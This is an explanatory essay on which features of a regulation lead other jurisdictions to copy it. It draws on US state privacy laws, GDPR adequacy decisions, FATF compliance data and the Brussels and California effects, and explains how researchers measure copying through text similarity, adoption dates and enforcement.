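# Which features of a regulation make other jurisdictions copy it

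## What it means for one jurisdiction to copy another's regulation

Governments seldom write a regulation from scratch. By the time a legislature takes up data protection or chemical safety, another government has usually regulated the subject already, and the drafters can borrow its approach, definitions or whole paragraphs of text. Political scientists have studied this borrowing for decades, first among the American states and later among countries. Some regulations spread to dozens of jurisdictions, while others spread to few or none.

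Most US states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws have followed a bill that failed in Washington State. California passed the first such law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in 2018. In 2019 Washington legislators introduced a different text, the Washington Privacy Act, which never passed, largely because they could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue companies under it. Virginia enacted a law based on the Washington bill, and other states followed. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, counted nineteen states with comprehensive laws, of which eighteen used the Washington framework and only California used its own. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed laws in 2026 that largely follow the same framework, according to the law firm Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026)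 puts the total at 24 because it includes Florida, which Francis leaves out because most of the Florida law reaches only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. On either count, no other state has closely copied California's law.

### Copying and what resembles it

Copying in law, which scholars often call "de jure" diffusion, means enacting rules taken wholly or partly from another jurisdiction. Colorado and Connecticut, for instance, adopted the Washington framework but added stronger protections, some of which came from California's law. Some governments openly acknowledge the borrowing. According to the think tank CEPA, which maps the spread of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Albania's parliament replaced a 2008 statute in December 2024 with one that explicitly aligns with GDPR. A copied law may still change very little if nobody applies or enforces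 it, so a count of enacted laws can overstate how far the rule has spread in practice.

A rule can also spread when companies follow it in places where no law requires them to ("de facto" diffusion). The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels Effect" for the worldwide spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU market, and people now use it loosely for almost any European influence. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four things that go by the name: EU law can apply directly to companies abroad whose actions have effects inside the EU; foreign legislatures can write EU rules into their own statutes; companies can extend EU rules to their worldwide operations because that suits them; and EU standards can enter treaties or technical standards, which other countries then implement. A foreign legislature copies EU law when it enacts the law's content, whether from the EU text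 or from a treaty, but no foreign government has copied anything when EU law merely applies abroad or a company chooses to follow it. Greenleaf notes that the adoption of large parts of GDPR by foreign legislatures, often cited as the leading case of the Brussels Effect, is an example of legislative copying, not of companies extending EU rules abroad.

Governments can adopt similar laws without borrowing from each other. Two governments may reach the same solution independently, or one event, such as a banking crisis, may push both towards it. In *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when a government's policy decisions depend systematically on other governments' earlier choices, which excludes both cases. Their null hypothesis is that each government decided alone. They take seriously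 the rival explanation that national economies opened in the late twentieth century because cheaper transport and communication raised the cost of staying closed for everybody. That alone could produce a wave of similar reforms without any government being influenced by another. They reply that each government must still decide how to respond to a common shock, and that other governments' responses affect its decision.

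The history of data privacy law shows how hard it is to tell copying from independent responses to the same problem. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* reports that 172 countries had such laws by March 2025, beginning with Sweden in 1973. The average pace was 3.3 new countries a year over the whole period and 5.4 a year since 2020. GDPR, in application since 2018, could have caused the acceleration by prompting other governments to act, but the acceleration fits equally well with personal data becoming a problem everywhere at about the same time. The total also includes laws decades older than GDPR. CEPA gives two reasons why countries choose European-style privacy rules: they share Europe's concerns, and they want data to keep flowing to and from Europe. A government that shares the concerns might have legislated even if the EU never had, whereas one protecting its data flows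 is reacting to European law.

Diffusion and copying do not always occur together. Francis cites work by Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and William McGeveran, who concluded that American states considering privacy bills were responding more to California's law than to GDPR. If they are right, California did much to prompt other states to consider privacy legislation, but those states took most of their text from elsewhere. Copying can also occur without diffusion, when a government that would have legislated anyway uses a foreign text to save effort.

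### Four ways in which one government's choice affects another's

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

Coercion means that a powerful state or organisation changes a weaker government's incentives in order to get the policy it prefers. The usual example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments on condition that they reform. Simmons and colleagues argue that, to establish coercion, a researcher should show that the IMF favoured the policy and that the countries adopting it were particularly dependent on IMF money. Even that may not be enough evidence, since some governments appear to accept IMF loans because they want the conditions. It can also be unclear whether a case counts as coercion. When dominant countries settle on a common approach, as they did with the Basel Accord on bank regulation,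 weaker countries may be expected to join, whether or not anybody intended to coerce them. Some scholars leave coercion off the list of mechanisms. *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi 2016) describes a consensus that covers only the other three.

Under competition, governments react to one another to attract or keep resources such as investment and export sales. As an example, Gilardi cites Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins, who found that a country is more likely to liberalise its international economic policies after countries with similar trade relationships have done so. Competition can also raise standards, and the evidence is overwhelmingly against simple theories that predict taxes and standards will fall everywhere. In the "California effect", a state with a large market sets strict environmental rules, and other states and even other countries follow because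 of that market's size.

A government learns when it adopts a policy because of its results elsewhere. American states, for example, were more likely to imitate children's health insurance programmes from states that had raised coverage while holding down costs. Policymakers also learn about politics. Gilardi found in earlier work that, in some circumstances, they are more likely to imitate a policy if the politicians who enacted it elsewhere won re-election. Learning does not guarantee a good outcome, because a government can draw the wrong lesson or look only at a few famous successes.

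In emulation, by contrast, the policy's results matter little. A government adopts a rule because its peers, or the experts and international organisations it listens to, have come to regard it as something a proper state has. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), a review article, attributes this view to constructivists, who trace policy norms to communities of experts and to international bodies. Gilardi describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof from a policy's advocates, when it is new, to its opponents, once it is widely accepted. State politicians who want a new tax can thus make it look less unfair by pointing to similar taxes nearby.

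Researchers struggle to tell which mechanism they have found. Martino Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed more than 100 studies and found that scholars used geographic closeness to measure learning about as often as they used it to measure emulation. A claim that a country "learned from" or "emulated" its neighbour therefore deserves some suspicion unless the evidence includes the government's reasons for acting.

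### The rule, its maker and its adopter

Even if we knew the mechanism, we would not know how much a regulation's design contributes to its spread, because three kinds of cause affect adoption. Some are features of the rule, such as the conditions it attaches to trade, the clarity of its text or the burden it places on business. Others are features of the jurisdiction that made it, chiefly the size of its market and its prestige. The rest are features of the adopter, such as its trade ties, the party in power and the capacity of its administration. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's work on smoking bans, which Gilardi summarises, illustrates how much the adopter can matter. Where many cities had already passed bans, well-resourced state legislatures became more likely to legislate and poorly resourced ones less likely.

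The effect of the rule itself is the hardest of these to isolate, and the American privacy laws show why. Market size can hardly explain why other states copied the Washington text, since California is the larger market. The two texts also differed in several respects at once. Francis suggests that California's law was too unstable to serve as a model. It began as a ballot initiative, was rushed through the legislature, changed again when voters approved amendments in 2020 and has since acquired extensive regulations. Its first version also lacked some common features of privacy laws elsewhere, including heightened protection for sensitive data and a right to correct errors. The Washington framework leaves enforcement to the state attorney general alone, whereas California now has a dedicated privacy agency as well. Francis also points to press reports of coordinated lobbying for the Washington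 framework. Lobbying is not a feature of the rule, although lobbyists presumably chose that text because they liked its contents. Comparing only these two texts cannot separate the effects of the four factors.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a rule's design from the effect of market power when comparing countries, because the two tend to occur together. Governments with large markets can attach conditions to their rules that governments with small markets cannot, since few foreigners would change their behaviour for access to a small market. Comparing several rules from one jurisdiction helps, because the market and prestige stay roughly the same while the design varies, but the subject matter varies too.

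### Conditions on firms and conditions on governments

A market access condition is a requirement that any firm, wherever it is based, must meet before it may sell in a jurisdiction. A recognition condition is a benefit that a jurisdiction grants only if it judges a foreign government's law to be good enough, so only the foreign government can earn it.

The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 contains an unusually pure recognition condition. The act gave chip designers ten years of protection against copying. Foreigners whose designs were first sold abroad could get that protection only if their own country protected American designs on much the same terms, or was making progress towards doing so. In the US Senate hearing record *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987), the senator who opened the session recalled that the sponsors had drafted the law to become "the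 worldwide standard" and had included incentives for other countries to enact equivalents. Goldberg's *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study* reports that nineteen countries had qualified for interim protection by the early 1990s, including Japan, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom.

The nineteen countries with interim protection had not necessarily copied the law, because they needed only to show "good faith efforts and reasonable progress" towards a treaty or a domestic statute. No country had yet received permanent protection, which required a presidential finding. Some of the nineteen also had their own chip industries and might have wanted such a law anyway. Goldberg, a lawyer who thought the results positive but the method "hardly ideal", suspected that resentment of American "arm-twisting" was making a multilateral agreement harder to reach.

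The EU tried something similar in 1996 with its Database Directive, which created a new right for companies that invest substantially in compiling a database. Companies from outside the EU could benefit only through a special agreement, and the EU would expect equivalent protection in return. The US Congress considered several bills and passed none. Yet *Abuse of Database Right* (Hugenholtz, 2005) reports that more than fifty states had adopted a database right or were about to, and attributes the spread outside the EU primarily to trade agreements in which the European Commission had included it. So the recognition condition alone did not persuade the United States, which had the largest stake, to adopt the right, while smaller trading partners accepted it as part of a wider bargain.

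These cases suggest the hypothesis that, in general, a government has less reason to legislate when its firms can meet a foreign market's condition themselves than when only the government can meet it. Suppose a foreign market requires a safety test. An exporter can pay for the test and sell its product, and a law at home would not improve its access. Now suppose the foreign market offers easier access only to firms from countries with an approved safety law. The exporter cannot meet that condition itself, so it has to lobby its own government, and every other exporter in the industry has the same interest.

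There are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A firm that already bears the cost of a foreign rule may want its government to impose the same rule on domestic rivals that do not export, in which case a market access condition would lead to copying after all. A recognition condition gives a government only as much incentive to copy as the benefit it offers, and it may reward a government for passing a law it does not intend to enforce.

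### The regimes that supply the evidence

Data protection, finance and chemical safety have rules of both types. GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data and binds many companies outside the EU that deal with people inside it. It also lets data flow freely to any country that the European Commission has found to protect personal data well enough, a finding called an adequacy decision.

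In finance, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for the capital that banks hold against losses. The standards have no legal force until national authorities write them into their own rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Countries review one another's laws and practice against the recommendations, and FATF publishes lists of the countries that fall short.

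REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, dates from 2006. It requires any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year to register it with safety data. The company bears the burden of proof and may not sell the chemical in the EU until it has registered it.

Frontier AI laws are much newer. California's 2025 law requires large developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but few governments abroad have done so.

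## How copying is detected and measured

To find out why governments copy some rules, researchers first need to know which governments copied them. A few governments, such as Albania's, say so openly. In most cases researchers have to infer copying from the wording of the laws, their adoption dates, or what officials do once a law is in force. These kinds of evidence often disagree. For example, a law can repeat a foreign statute word for word but have no effect in practice, and a government can adopt a foreign rule entirely in its own words.

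### Wording

The simplest way to compare two texts is to measure how much vocabulary they share. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Jaccard distance is one minus that figure, so a distance of 0 means the texts use exactly the same words and a distance of 1 means they have none in common.

Suppose one country's statute reads "personal data means any information about an individual", and another's reads "personal data means all information identifying an individual". Each definition has eight distinct words. They share six (personal, data, means, information, an, individual) and use ten distinct words between them, so the similarity is 6/10 and the distance is 0.4.

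Cosine distance also accounts for how often each word appears. It treats each text as a list of word counts, A and B, and equals 1 − (A·B)/(|A||B|). Multiplying the two counts for each word and adding the results gives A·B. The length of a list, |A| or |B|, is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. In the example every count is one, so A·B is 6 and each length is √8, which gives a similarity of 6/8 and a distance of 0.25. The same two definitions are 0.4 apart on one measure and 0.25 apart on the other, and neither number means much until we have applied the measure to texts whose relationship we already know.

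McNicholas and Crum's presentation *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (2024) provides such benchmarks. It compares n-grams, which are short runs of text, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Texts compared | Known relationship | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | Copying | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | Influence | 0.632 | 0.162 |
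| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | Influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| Italy's 1988 rule on second-hand testimony and the US hearsay rules | Influence | 0.921 | 0.710 |
| US and German tax rules on charities | None | 0.926 | 0.795 |

The Indian act is a known copy, yet its Jaccard distance from its source is more than 0.5, so a distance above 0.5 is not evidence against copying. Data protection laws are on average 0.752 apart on the Jaccard measure and 0.386 on the cosine measure. A typical pair is therefore slightly closer than the first American copyright act was to its British predecessor. This suggests common ancestry, but the laws are far from word-for-word copies.

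McNicholas and Crum find that data protection laws have become more alike over time, as more jurisdictions adopt a simplified version of the European template, and that near-direct copies are more common than ever. Yet grouping by region seems more common than direct copying of GDPR or the EU directive that preceded it. For example, Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda both allow organisations to process personal data in order to administer justice, a ground that is not on GDPR's list. Zambia and Zimbabwe also have similar lists of grounds, but of the two, only Zimbabwe accepts implied consent, and only Zambia requires organisations to assess the impact of risky data processing in advance.

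A close match does not show who copied whom. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 also contained the ground about administering justice, so the two Caribbean states could each have taken it from Britain without looking at the other's law. Regional model laws create the same difficulty, as does a consultant who drafts for several governments. In all these cases, only the drafting history (earlier drafts, committee reports, the consultant's instructions) could show where the words came from.

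Rewording causes the opposite error. "Private records are details concerning some human being" has no words in common with the first definition above, so the distance is 1, although a court might well apply the two in the same way. The Italian rule in the table is a real example. It is known to have been influenced by American rules, yet its Jaccard distance from them is almost the same as the distance between two unrelated tax provisions. Differences of language and legal style presumably account for much of that distance. By contrast, replacing "means" with "excludes" in the first definition reverses its effect but produces a distance of only 0.22 from the original.

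Measuring copying by shared wording could bias conclusions about which features make a regulation spread, because it misses principles that each country writes in its own terms. A researcher who uses this measure will tend to find that self-contained, quotable texts spread best, whether or not they do.

The choice of measure can also change which documents appear more heavily copied. McNicholas and Crum compare data protection laws with gaming compacts, the agreements between American states and tribes that govern casinos. If "similar" means a Jaccard distance below 0.69, 14.1% of data protection pairs and 12.6% of gaming compact pairs are similar. If it means a cosine distance below 0.2, the figures are 1.4% and 7.4%.

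McNicholas and Crum also combine texts with dates to ask why governments copy. They define learning as taking account of the outcomes of foreign legislation, and imitation as copying without waiting to observe them. The four most similar pairs of data protection laws are on average 3.5 years apart. The gap is more than eight years for gaming compacts and at least 28 years for bills of rights in places with a shared legal origin. Periods of stasis, when adoption pauses, make up 13.5% of the history of data protection laws, compared with 75.7% for gaming compacts. McNicholas and Crum conclude that imitation, which they also call emulation, appears to drive many new adoptions.

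The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence is thin. Four pairs of laws is a small sample, and the drafters of the later law in a pair may have worked from some other text. Three and a half years is long enough to see whether a law has provoked lawsuits or complaints from business, but perhaps not whether it has protected privacy. We would also expect steady adoption without pauses if personal data had simply become a problem in one country after another.

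### Dates

If governments respond to one another, adoption by some should change the chance that others adopt. Researchers test this with event history analysis, which follows each government from the year a policy first appears until the year that government adopts it. For each year, the analysis estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a government that has not yet adopted the policy will do so. If forty states still lack a law in January and two of them pass it by December, the hazard for that year is 2/40, or 5%. Researchers can then test whether the hazard is higher for rich states, for example, or for states whose neighbours already have the law. Governments that never adopt stay in the data throughout, so the analysis keeps information that a study of adopters alone would lose.

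DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, applied the method to 602 laws that American states adopted between the 1950s and the 2010s, on subjects such as education, abortion, health and crime. They took 549 of the laws from a database that political scientists compiled and the other 53 from economics papers, so that the sample would include prominent policies.

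DellaVigna and Kim measure influence by testing whether the states most like a given state have adopted a law more often than chance would predict. Suppose a state lacks the law and 16 of the other 47 states in the sample, which excludes Alaska and Hawaii, have it. If adoption were random, about five of those 16 would be among the state's fifteen most similar states. The score is the probability that chance would have produced fewer adopters among those fifteen than there actually are, minus the probability that it would have produced more. It can range from −1 to 1, and is 0.01 with five adopters among the fifteen and 0.998 with ten.

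They calculate the score for four types of similarity: geography, demographic and economic make-up, the Republican share of the vote in the last two presidential elections, and party control of the state government. For party control, the comparison group consists of the states that the same party controls, or the states with divided government. The scores then enter an equation for the probability p that a state adopts the law in a given year:

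log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline for the law + effects of the state's own characteristics + sum of (weight × similarity score)

The weights measure how well each type of similarity predicts adoption. Geography has been a steady predictor, with a weight of 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s. The weight on similar voting rose from 0.10 to 0.48 over the same period. Party control was an inconsistent predictor until the 1990s, but by the 2010s it was the strongest, at 0.64, for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers. For a state with a 5% chance of adopting a law in a given year, about the recent average, raising the party score from 0 to 1 would lift that chance to about 9%. Raising the geography score by the same amount would lift it to a little over 7%.

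DellaVigna and Kim illustrate the change by simulating the spread of an imaginary policy that California introduces in 2000. The policy spreads mainly through the West with the 1990s weights. With the 2010s weights, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic states of the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

Similar voting might only mean that voters in those states want the same things. To check, DellaVigna and Kim added survey data on voters' policy views, along with migration between states as a rough measure of how information flows. In the 33 states with good enough survey data, these additions cut the recent weight on vote share from 0.41 to 0.29 but hardly changed the weight on party control, from 0.58 to 0.55. DellaVigna and Kim infer that parties, and not only voters, now shape what states adopt.

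The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows that politics can outweigh a generous offer. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016, and 90% after that. Republican-voting states still tended to adopt the expansion late or not at all, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When Medicaid itself began in 1966, on less generous terms, a state's politics did not predict how quickly it joined. All states had the same federal offer, so its design cannot explain why some accepted and others refused.

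Researchers can learn a lot from studies like this one about which governments follow which, but much less about which rules spread. DellaVigna and Kim's model gives every law its own baseline rate of adoption in each decade. That baseline combines the effects of everything that makes a law attractive everywhere, such as clear drafting or a light burden on business. To measure the effect of design, a researcher would have to compare the baselines of laws with different designs, which requires knowing what the laws contain. The data set has adoption dates and a one-line description of each law, but not the text.

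Common shocks are a well-known problem for this method. DellaVigna and Kim stress that most of their results are descriptive, because neighbouring states may adopt the same law in response to the same event or after visits from the same lobbyist. The COVID-19 pandemic was an extreme case because it hit every state within weeks, which would be enough to explain why they all acted at about the same time. However, when DellaVigna and Kim examined 76 state pandemic policies week by week, they found that adoption still followed geography, demography and, above all, party control. Party control had played no such role in the spread of 28 vaccination policies since 1980. The shock alone therefore does not explain the pattern, but copying remains unproven because governors of the same party may have reacted alike without watching each other.

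DellaVigna and Kim come closest to causal evidence when they look at states that moved from divided government to one-party control. After the switch, a state became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt laws that leaned the new government's way than laws that leaned the other way, and the effect appeared only after 1990. This is good evidence that party control affects what a state adopts, but not that the new governments copied allied states, since they could have got their bills from somewhere else.

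States that adopt the same policy may well have got it from a common source rather than from one another. The database behind most of the sample includes 187 policies from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts non-partisan legislation for the states to enact. When several states in a row adopt one of its acts, they appear from the dates to be copying one another, though each has taken its text from the commission. DellaVigna and Kim also name the American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies "copy-and-paste" legislation, as a type of organisation that might explain the growing importance of party.

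An event history analysis of the American privacy laws would be wrong in a different way. A data set of enacted laws would omit the failed Washington bill, so California's law would seem to be the model for all the states that followed. Comparing the wording would quickly correct the mistake.

### Application

Comparing the wording of laws or their adoption dates cannot distinguish a working law from one that officials ignore. A faithful translation of a foreign statute counts as a near-perfect copy when measured by wording and as an adoption when measured by date, even if no regulator ever opens a case under it. Copying a rule into law without applying or enforcing it is called paper compliance.

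The best-known study of the problem concerns finance in East Asia. After the 1997 financial crisis, international institutions pressed governments there to adopt Western practices in bank supervision, corporate governance and financial disclosure. *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (Walter 2004) treated the region as a test of whether such codes could start a worldwide "race to the top" in regulation. *Governing finance*, also by Walter, found varying degrees of what he calls "mock" compliance in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. The crisis had left companies weak, and families owned many of them, so real compliance would have been very costly for the private sector and politically difficult for governments. *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia* (Carney 2011) also concluded that the region's governments and firms generally feigned compliance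 with international corporate governance standards.

Outsiders can quickly check whether a statute exists, but it takes them much longer to find out whether anyone enforces it. A government that faces pressure from abroad and resistance at home can therefore pass the law to satisfy foreigners and leave it unenforced to satisfy local firms. If this explanation is right, paper compliance should be most common when the benefit of adopting a rule depends on the text alone.

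Anti-money-laundering rules offer unusually good data on the gap between law and practice, because FATF scores the two separately. Since it revised its method in 2013, its assessors have rated both countries' technical compliance, meaning whether their laws and institutions meet each of FATF's 40 recommendations, and their effectiveness in achieving 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers and confiscating the proceeds of crime. FATF noted when it adopted the method that no other standard-setting body had done this. Each outcome gets one of four ratings. According to a guide by the Isle of Man's gambling regulator, the GSC, "substantial" means a country largely achieves the outcome and needs only moderate improvements, while "low" means it achieves the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all.

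The technical score also works well when countries reword the rules. FATF expects countries to adapt its recommendations to their own circumstances, so assessors check whether a rule does what the recommendation requires, whatever its wording.

Countries put FATF's recommendations into law far more often than they apply them effectively. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 recommendations in their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. One of the widest gaps was in revealing who really owns companies and trusts, where 52% of assessed jurisdictions had adequate rules but only 9% were substantially effective. Only 10% had effective systems for supervising banks and other businesses. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and pay too little attention to results.

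More recent figures are similar. FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025) states that 80% of jurisdictions had the required laws and institutions by mid-2024. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025), a non-profit that analyses FATF's ratings, put average effectiveness at 28% in 2024, down from 30% in 2021. The 80% is a share of countries and the 28% is an average score, so one can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. Countries scored best on international cooperation, at 44%, and worst on investigating and punishing money laundering, at 20%.

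The fall in average effectiveness between 2021 and 2024 must come mainly from weaker performers that FATF evaluated later, because FATF does not reassess effectiveness in the follow-up reports it publishes between full evaluations. The 2021 average covers 115 jurisdictions and the 2024 average covers 178. If the scores of the first 115 stayed the same, the other 63 must have averaged about 24%. The Basel Institute on Governance says that countries are becoming more compliant on paper but less effective in practice. The data do not quite support the claim about effectiveness, since they do not show that any country got worse.

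Follow-up reports also widen the measured gap, because they reassess technical compliance but not enforcement, and the new ratings are nearly always higher. Jurisdictions reviewed by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's evaluation body, have received 193 upgrades and nine downgrades, according to the Council of Europe's *Progress in measures to combat money laundering*. The Basel Institute found that average technical compliance rose by 12 percentage points across 113 jurisdictions with follow-up reports. Mauritius and Botswana gained the most, 52 and 50 points, and both have at some time been on FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring. A country that passed good laws and began to enforce them two years after its evaluation would have a new score for the laws and an old one for the enforcement.

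Even so, the gap is too large and persistent to come only from the scoring. It has also appeared in the newer area of virtual assets, such as cryptocurrency, where FATF's "travel rule" requires firms to pass on information about the sender and recipient of a transfer. FATF (2026) found that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had legislated for the rule, up from 73% a year earlier, but that many had yet to turn their legal frameworks for virtual assets into effective supervision and enforcement.

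A low effectiveness score can have causes other than mock compliance in Walter's sense. According to FATF's 2022 report, many governments scored low on understanding and responding to risk because they had only recently assessed their risks and had not yet had time to coordinate a response. Resources probably matter too. More than 80% of FATF's own members, which tend to have large economies and financial sectors, were at least substantially effective on this outcome, compared with 19% of the countries that belong only to its regional counterparts. A high score is also limited evidence, since critics point out that several of the top performers are favourite places to hide and launder money.

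Tracking whether enforcement improves in the years after a law passes helps distinguish a government that is pretending to enforce it from one that is slow or short of staff. FATF has so far measured effectiveness only once for most countries, but it recently began a new round of evaluations. Boguslavska (2025), in *Basel AML Index 2025*, expects the method to change less than it did in 2013, so researchers should soon be able to compare a country's enforcement with its earlier record.

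## Conditions on firms that want to sell in a market

A market access condition applies only to firms that want to sell in the regulated market and requires nothing of foreign governments. Governments have still copied several such rules, and Bradford's account of the Brussels Effect is the best-known attempt to explain why. In this account, companies first find it cheaper to follow the strict rule everywhere than to run separate operations, then press their own governments to impose the same rule on their competitors. The two steps need separate evidence, because a company can follow a foreign rule for decades without its government enacting it.

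### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, names five conditions that must hold before companies treat one jurisdiction's rule as a worldwide standard.

The jurisdiction's market must be large relative to what a firm can sell elsewhere. The EU's End-of-Life Vehicles Directive, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars, had little effect on American carmakers because they sold virtually no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which had a strong presence there, adapted.

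A jurisdiction with a large market also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and resources to write and enforce rules, including the power to shut out firms that do not comply. Without that capacity, it cannot use its market to influence other jurisdictions' rules.

For firms to follow a country's rules in other markets too, those rules must be stricter than other countries' rules, since a product that satisfies the strictest regulator can usually be sold anywhere. When two countries are each stricter on different points, a firm that cannot separate its markets may follow the stricter rule on each point, a combination that neither country requires.

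The target of the rule must be unable to leave the jurisdiction. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of toys or food, so a manufacturer must comply or give up those customers. Capital is more mobile, so if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could take their business to another financial centre.

These four conditions explain why foreign firms follow EU rules when they sell in the EU, but not why they would follow them elsewhere. Bradford therefore adds a fifth condition, non-divisibility, which means that the firm finds it impossible or too expensive to treat markets differently. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had already cleared. This ended the deal everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the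 obstacle is practical, as when farmers who grow both genetically modified and conventional crops need separate fields, equipment and storage. Often firms save money by making one product in large volumes. Where such obstacles are missing, firms follow the EU rule only in the EU. Film distributors, for example, sell DVDs with different codes for different regions, and an employer can give its European staff longer holidays without offering them to anyone else.

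Bradford regards market size and divisibility as largely given, and capacity, strictness and the choice of target as political decisions. On this view, legislators have limited control over whether a rule spreads.

However, drafting can also affect divisibility. When the EU brought airlines into its emissions trading scheme, it made them hold permits for the whole of any flight that landed or took off in Europe. Only 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace, but an airline could not comply for that stretch alone. The United States, China and others objected to this design, and the EU suspended the scheme for intercontinental flights in 2012. Bradford argues that foreign governments can do little to resist EU rules, but this case suggests they can do more when a rule visibly covers activity in their own territory.

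### When one standard costs less than two

The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, states the firm's choice more exactly. A firm that already sells in the strict market compares the cost of extending the strict version to its other customers with the cost of keeping two versions. Let c be the extra cost of making one unit to the strict standard, Q the number of units the firm sells each year where the standard does not apply, and F the yearly cost of running a separate line. Uniform compliance is cheaper if

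c × Q < F

Suppose the strict version costs $2 more per unit and a separate line costs $30 million a year. Making only the strict version is then cheaper for a firm that sells fewer than 15 million units a year outside the strict market. A firm that sells 10 million units there would pay $20 million to upgrade them all, while a firm that sells 20 million would pay $40 million and so runs two lines.

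The term c includes only costs that rise with sales. If a company redesigns its product once to satisfy the EU, using the new design elsewhere costs nothing extra. So we should expect rules that impose mainly one-off costs to spread through firms more easily than rules that make every unit more expensive.

Firms may also adopt the strict version because customers like it. If buyers outside the strict market would pay p dollars more for it, the condition becomes (c − p) × Q < F. If p is $0.75, the firm that sells 20 million units faces a net cost of $25 million instead of $40 million and switches to a single version. Frankenreiter thinks researchers should separate this voluntary compliance from compliance that saves the cost of a second line. Voluntary compliance gives customers outside the strict market something they value, while the other kind may leave them paying for a standard that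 neither they nor their legislators wanted.

### What websites did after GDPR

Privacy looked like a strong example of companies applying one jurisdiction's rules everywhere. Bradford cited Google as a company that could not easily isolate its European data, and in 2018 both Google and Facebook offered much the same revised privacy terms to users everywhere. Frankenreiter checked whether other companies did the same. He collected privacy policies from 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, a period that includes GDPR taking effect in May 2018. Of these sites, 357 were popular American ones, and most of the rest formed a European comparison group.

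Many American sites rewrote their privacy policies in spring 2018, but the changes did not necessarily give Americans new rights. Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but reserved certain rights in it for European users. Frankenreiter looked for such differences in a sample of 150 American sites whose policies human readers had scored against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the sites met more than half of the requirements for their European users, but only 10 did so for their American users.

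He then looked at the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies for anyone, and asked which of them gave Americans and Europeans the same protection. The inequality predicts that small sites would be more likely to do so, since they have fewer users to extend the rights to and would save the same fixed cost of a second system. It also predicts that sites with a large share of European visitors would be more likely to. Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, and he found no clear relationship with the share of European visitors. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to have a uniform policy. In his model, a dating site with 22 million monthly visitors, 10% of them European, has an 81% chance of having one, compared with 24% for an otherwise similar shopping site. Running separate systems probably costs dating and adult sites no more than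 it costs a shop, but their customers have more reason to care about privacy.

The sample of seventy sites is small and includes only popular ones, so it contains few of the small firms that could least afford a second system. Privacy policies are also only companies' descriptions of what they do. Frankenreiter cites work by Christian Peukert and co-authors, who found that websites reduced their use of outside services after GDPR even in situations the law did not cover, a change that policy texts would not show. Still, most of the sites that improved their terms for Europeans excluded Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that separation was too expensive. Applying different practices by location was once hard, but it is now easy because services can work out roughly where a visitor is.

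GDPR is nevertheless among the most widely copied regulations. If few companies extended it voluntarily, lobbying by companies that had already adapted is unlikely to be the main reason other countries copied it, although firms elsewhere may have behaved differently from American ones. Adequacy decisions, which reward governments directly, are a more likely cause.

### From firms' behaviour to foreign law

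The second step in Bradford's account comes from the political scientist David Vogel, who is usually credited with the term "California effect". An exporter that has paid to meet a strict foreign standard can remove its domestic rivals' cost advantage by persuading its own government to apply the standard to everyone. As Frankenreiter points out, Vogel's original argument was about this lobbying, not about carmakers selling one design across the whole country.

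The inequality helps predict which side a company will take. Suppose the firm that sells 10 million units outside the strict market sells 4 million of them at home. It uses the strict version everywhere, which adds $8 million a year to the cost of its home sales. A home law requiring that version would add nothing to its costs but would raise its rivals' costs, so the firm has a reason to support it.

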